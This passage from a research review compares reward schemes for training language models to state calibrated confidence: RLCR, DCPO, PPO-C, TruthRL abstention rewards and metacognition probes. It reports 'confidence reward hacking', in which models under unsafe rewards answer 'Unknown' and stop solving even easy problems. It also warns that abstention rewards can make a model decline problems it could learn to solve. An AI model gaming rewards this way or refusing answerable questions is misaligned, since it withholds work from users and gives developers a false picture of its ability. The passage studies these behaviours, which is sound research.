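With the doubled penalty, accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, which fits the prediction that the model gives up when its chance of being right is below 50%. By the end of training, a model with an unsafe reward sometimes wrote "Unknown" with 0% confidence. On a third dataset, BigMath, the doubled penalty had almost no effect, even though only about 32% of answers to the hard questions were right. The theory can identify when giving up earns a higher reward, but it doesn't predict whether a model will learn to do so during training.

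Tan and colleagues call this behaviour "confidence reward hacking". The label fits the DeepMath results, where the model stopped solving even easy problems, but it fits the HotpotQA results less clearly. A reward that makes a model decline to answer whenever its chance of being right is below 50% has the same effect as an exam that takes off one point for each error, and some users would want that. Declining is a fault only if the developer wanted a labelled guess rather than no answer.

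Safe rewards can also reduce accuracy. The reward with equally likely thresholds passes every theoretical test, yet it lowered accuracy by 20 points on the easy DeepMath questions. Tan and colleagues' summary that safe rewards keep accuracy "largely similar" leaves out this case.

### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

Ma and colleagues argue that rewards such as RLCR's have a more general problem. For one question, let $R$ be 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, and let $\phi$ be the confidence attached to each response. Their proposition makes two assumptions. The model's average confidence is higher than its accuracy, and right responses carry higher confidence than wrong ones, so that $\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) > 0$. They then compare the direction of training that raises accuracy, $\nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}}$, with the direction that lowers the calibration loss $\ell$, $\nabla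 J_{\mathrm{cal}}$:

$$\langle \nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}}, \nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R,\phi) < 0$$

Here $c$ is average confidence, and $\partial\ell/\partial c$ is positive for an overconfident model because more confidence increases the loss. A negative product means that a step towards one goal moves the model partly away from the other.

If half of a model's responses to a question are right and state 90% confidence, and the other half are wrong and state 80%, its average confidence is 85% but its accuracy is 50%. Training could lower average confidence by making the 80% responses more common, but this would also lower accuracy because all of those responses are wrong.

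Ma and colleagues' proof is incomplete because it holds accuracy fixed when working out how calibration loss changes. The loss compares confidence with accuracy, and training changes both. If the share of right responses in the example rises to 60%, average confidence rises only to 86%, and the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 35 percentage points to 26. Because confidence lies between 0 and 1, moving probability from wrong responses to right ones can never raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy. If the loss is the square of the gap, the conflict disappears once accuracy is allowed to change.

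A related conflict can still arise in practice, because GRPO applies one advantage to every token of a response. When every attempt at a question fails, RLCR gives a reward of −0.01 to a wrong answer with 10% confidence and −0.81 to one with 90%. Training then reinforces the whole 10% response, including the reasoning that led to the wrong answer. Dividing advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards makes this worse. If half of the failed attempts state 10% and half state 20%, their rewards differ by only 0.03, but the division makes their advantages as large as on a question where half of the attempts succeed.

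Decoupled calibration policy optimization (DCPO), a method from Ma and colleagues, uses separate rewards for the answer and the confidence stated after it. The reward for the reasoning and answer depends on whether the answer is right, and it is used to train only those tokens. The confidence tokens are trained only on the second reward, which is the negative distance between the stated confidence and a target. The target is halfway between the attempt's own result (100% if right, 0% if wrong) and the accuracy of the group of attempts at the same question. If six of eight attempts are right, the target is 87.5% for a right attempt and 37.5% for a wrong one.

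| Qwen3-8B, stated confidence, five mathematics tests | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |

DCPO's headline result, a fall in ECE from 0.435 to 0.128, is measured against the untrained model. RLCR achieved nearly all of that reduction, so DCPO's main advantage over RLCR is accuracy. DCPO matched the 60.4% accuracy that GRPO reached when the prompt did not ask for a confidence score. RLCR was about four points less accurate than that, but less than one point below the 57.4% that GRPO scored when the prompt did ask for one. Compared with GRPO under that second prompt, RLCR did better on three of the five tests and worse on two small sets of competition problems. Ma and colleagues illustrate the loss of accuracy with one of those two sets, on which GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%.

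In other results from the same paper, RLCR was less accurate than GRPO on all five mathematics tests with both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B, and on three programming tests with Qwen3-8B, by up to 7.5 points. When Ma and colleagues stopped DCPO from crediting the two parts separately, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258, so the separation did help in their setting.

These losses conflict with Damani and colleagues' claim that the calibration term does not reduce accuracy. In their own tests, RLCR was 0.9 points less accurate than ordinary reinforcement learning on HotpotQA and 0.2 points less accurate on mathematics. Their theorem and Ma and colleagues' account can both be right, because the theorem concerns the best possible model, which loses no accuracy, while Ma and colleagues study the steps training takes to get there. Tan and colleagues provide a useful third comparison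 because they required a confidence score under every reward. Their RLCR model lost about two points on DeepMath and about one point or less on most other sets. Division by the standard deviation could explain part of the difference between their results and Ma and colleagues', since Ma and colleagues' version of GRPO includes it and Tan and colleagues left it out, but nobody has tested this directly.

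DCPO also has a theoretical weakness. Tan and colleagues point out that its confidence reward is not a proper scoring rule. If 70% of attempts are right and the model can't tell which, the target confidence is 85% for right attempts and 35% for wrong ones. Stating 85% every time minimises the average distance from these targets, so the reward favours overstating confidence by 15 points. DCPO's low measured error suggests that this bias did little harm in these tests.

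### Correcting the reward model

RLCR and DCPO need answers that a program can check. Leng and colleagues wanted a method for ordinary preference training, which has no such answers. They had shown that reward models give the same answer a higher score when it comes with a high confidence number, and tried two ways to correct this.

The first, PPO-M, retrains the reward model. For each preference pair, they made four versions: the chosen answer with a high and a low confidence score, and the rejected answer with each. The reward model learns to prefer the high score on the chosen answer and the low score on the rejected one. The second correction, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence score from the response, obtains a reward $\hat r$ for the rest, and compares this with a running average $\bar r$ of recent rewards. With stated confidence $s$ between 0 and 1, the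 final reward is

$$r = \hat r + 2(\hat r - \bar r)(s - 0.5)$$

An answer one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. The gain and loss are reversed for an answer one point below average.

On Llama 3 8B, both corrections, PPO-M and PPO-C, lowered ECE on all six tests compared with the same training under the original reward model. On common-sense questions, ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.12 with PPO-M and 0.05 with PPO-C. On common misconceptions, it fell from 0.55 to 0.40 with PPO-M and 0.35 with PPO-C. Calibration remained poor on school mathematics problems that the model answered directly, with an ECE of at least 0.80 and about one answer in ten right. Scores on two tests of general conversation stayed close to those of ordinary PPO.

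Discrimination hardly improved. When the model answered directly, its AUROC after either correction was between 0.49 and 0.61, so its confidence was a poor guide to which answers were wrong. The model mostly lowered its confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would give a reader a more realistic impression of its overall reliability but little help in choosing which answers to check.

The PPO-C reward may explain part of this. It is linear in $s$, so its highest value is always at one end of the range. A model maximises the reward by stating 100% when it expects an answer to score above average and 0% otherwise, so it has no incentive to state 70%. The score comes from the reward model and does not directly measure truth, so a confident error with a high score would still earn a bonus.

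### Rewards for "I don't know"

Developers can encourage a model to abstain when it is unsure by scoring abstention above a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (2025) uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a hallucination. In a comparison run, an ordinary right-or-wrong reward soon reduced abstention almost to zero, while the three-level reward kept it at a meaningful level.

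Abstaining has a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right is below 50%, as in an exam that deducts one point for each error. The same threshold applies within a GRPO group. If $C$ of $G$ attempts are right and $W$ are wrong, the average reward is $(C-W)/G$. An abstention earns 0, which is above this average only if wrong attempts outnumber right ones. In *TruthRL*, abstention rose over training in groups where it had the advantage, and fell in groups that contained both an abstention and a right answer.

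The arithmetic also shows how a model could come to overuse "I don't know". Early in training, it may get only 30% of some type of problem right, so the reward pushes it towards abstaining. Further practice might have raised that share to 80%. But once every attempt at a question is an abstention, all the attempts earn the same reward and the question no longer affects training. The model then keeps declining problems it could have learned to solve.

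Experiments give some support to this worry. Qwen2.5-3B stopped solving DeepMath problems under all three unsafe rewards in the table above, though it reached 53% on the easy ones with the right-or-wrong reward. Shi and colleagues rewarded models for declining unanswerable mathematics problems. They tested the models only on unanswerable factual questions, so their results don't rule out that the models learned to decline factual questions in general. A fair test of abstention training has to measure needless refusals as well as the errors the training prevents.

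Rewarding abstention also trains a single confidence threshold into the model, although the best threshold depends on the user. If the model instead states its confidence accurately, a simple program can hide answers below whatever level the user chooses.

### What a model learns about its own accuracy

Good results on familiar questions may not show which skill a model is using. It might detect that it lacks an answer, or it might have learned that it tends to do badly on a certain subject. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) investigates which of these skills training produces.

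Researchers trained ten open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, how much probability they would give to the right option. The questions covered general academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic, and whole topics were kept out of training for testing. The researchers used supervised training on known results, not reinforcement learning, and read the prediction from a small probe instead of asking for a number in words. Before training, the models' stated confidence had a correlation of 0.04 with accuracy, compared with 0.73 for the probe's predictions after training. An unknown part of that difference comes from the switch from stated confidence to a probe.

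Yax and colleagues then compared the predictions with a second quantity, consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are on one option:

$$\mathrm{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are, and $M$ is the number of options. If a model gives 97% probability to a wrong option and 1% to each of the other three, its accuracy on that question is 1% but its consistency is 88%.

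On medical questions, the predictions that one model, Qwen3.5-9B, made of its own accuracy correlated more strongly with the consistency of its answers (0.94) than with their accuracy (0.81). It predicted high accuracy on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, the predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), but the test problems, though new, were very similar to the training problems. When the researchers gave science and medical questions to the models trained on arithmetic, the predictions again followed consistency more closely. Across all the datasets, the less a question resembled the training questions, the more closely the predictions matched consistency instead of accuracy.

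Consistency tracking also appeared earlier in training. Yax and colleagues suggest that the models learned it as a general skill, since they can detect how settled their own answer is on any subject. Accuracy tracking looks more like a record of past results on familiar topics, which an outside observer could build without access to the model's internal activity.

The difference is modest for most questions, because consistent answers are usually right more often than scattered ones, but it matters when a model consistently gives the same wrong answer. This training would help a model express low confidence when it guesses a stranger's birthday, since its guesses vary, but not when it repeats a popular myth it has learned. Cheang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion when they studied hidden states, which were little help in detecting errors that came from a strong false association.

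The finding may also explain why RLCR's calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on unfamiliar tests, though nobody has repeated the analysis on a model trained with RLCR. Yax and colleagues used fairly small models that answered without reasoning. A model that checks its work may find some consistent errors that a prediction made in advance would miss.

### What the paired experiments establish

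The clearest way to test whether a reward causes overconfidence is to train copies of one model on different rewards. Damani et al., Ma et al. and Tan et al. did this. In each case, the copy rewarded only for correct answers overstated its confidence, while the copy also penalised for overconfidence stated less confidence. *TruthRL*'s two runs show that abstention also depends on the reward. The effect of reinforcement learning on stated confidence therefore depends on what developers reward.

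Damani and colleagues' base model already overstated its confidence, and ordinary training mainly failed to correct this, so the right-or-wrong reward is not the only cause of overconfidence. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with at most about 14 billion parameters, tested on questions with one short answer that a program can check. Tan and colleagues note that errors in the checking could distort the confidence a model learns, and that their theory does not cover partly right answers.

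These methods also train models to state their confidence as a number. The researchers asked for that number and measured it, but they did not test whether a model that has learned to write "40%" on request will also write "I'm not sure" in an ordinary reply, where most readers would need it.
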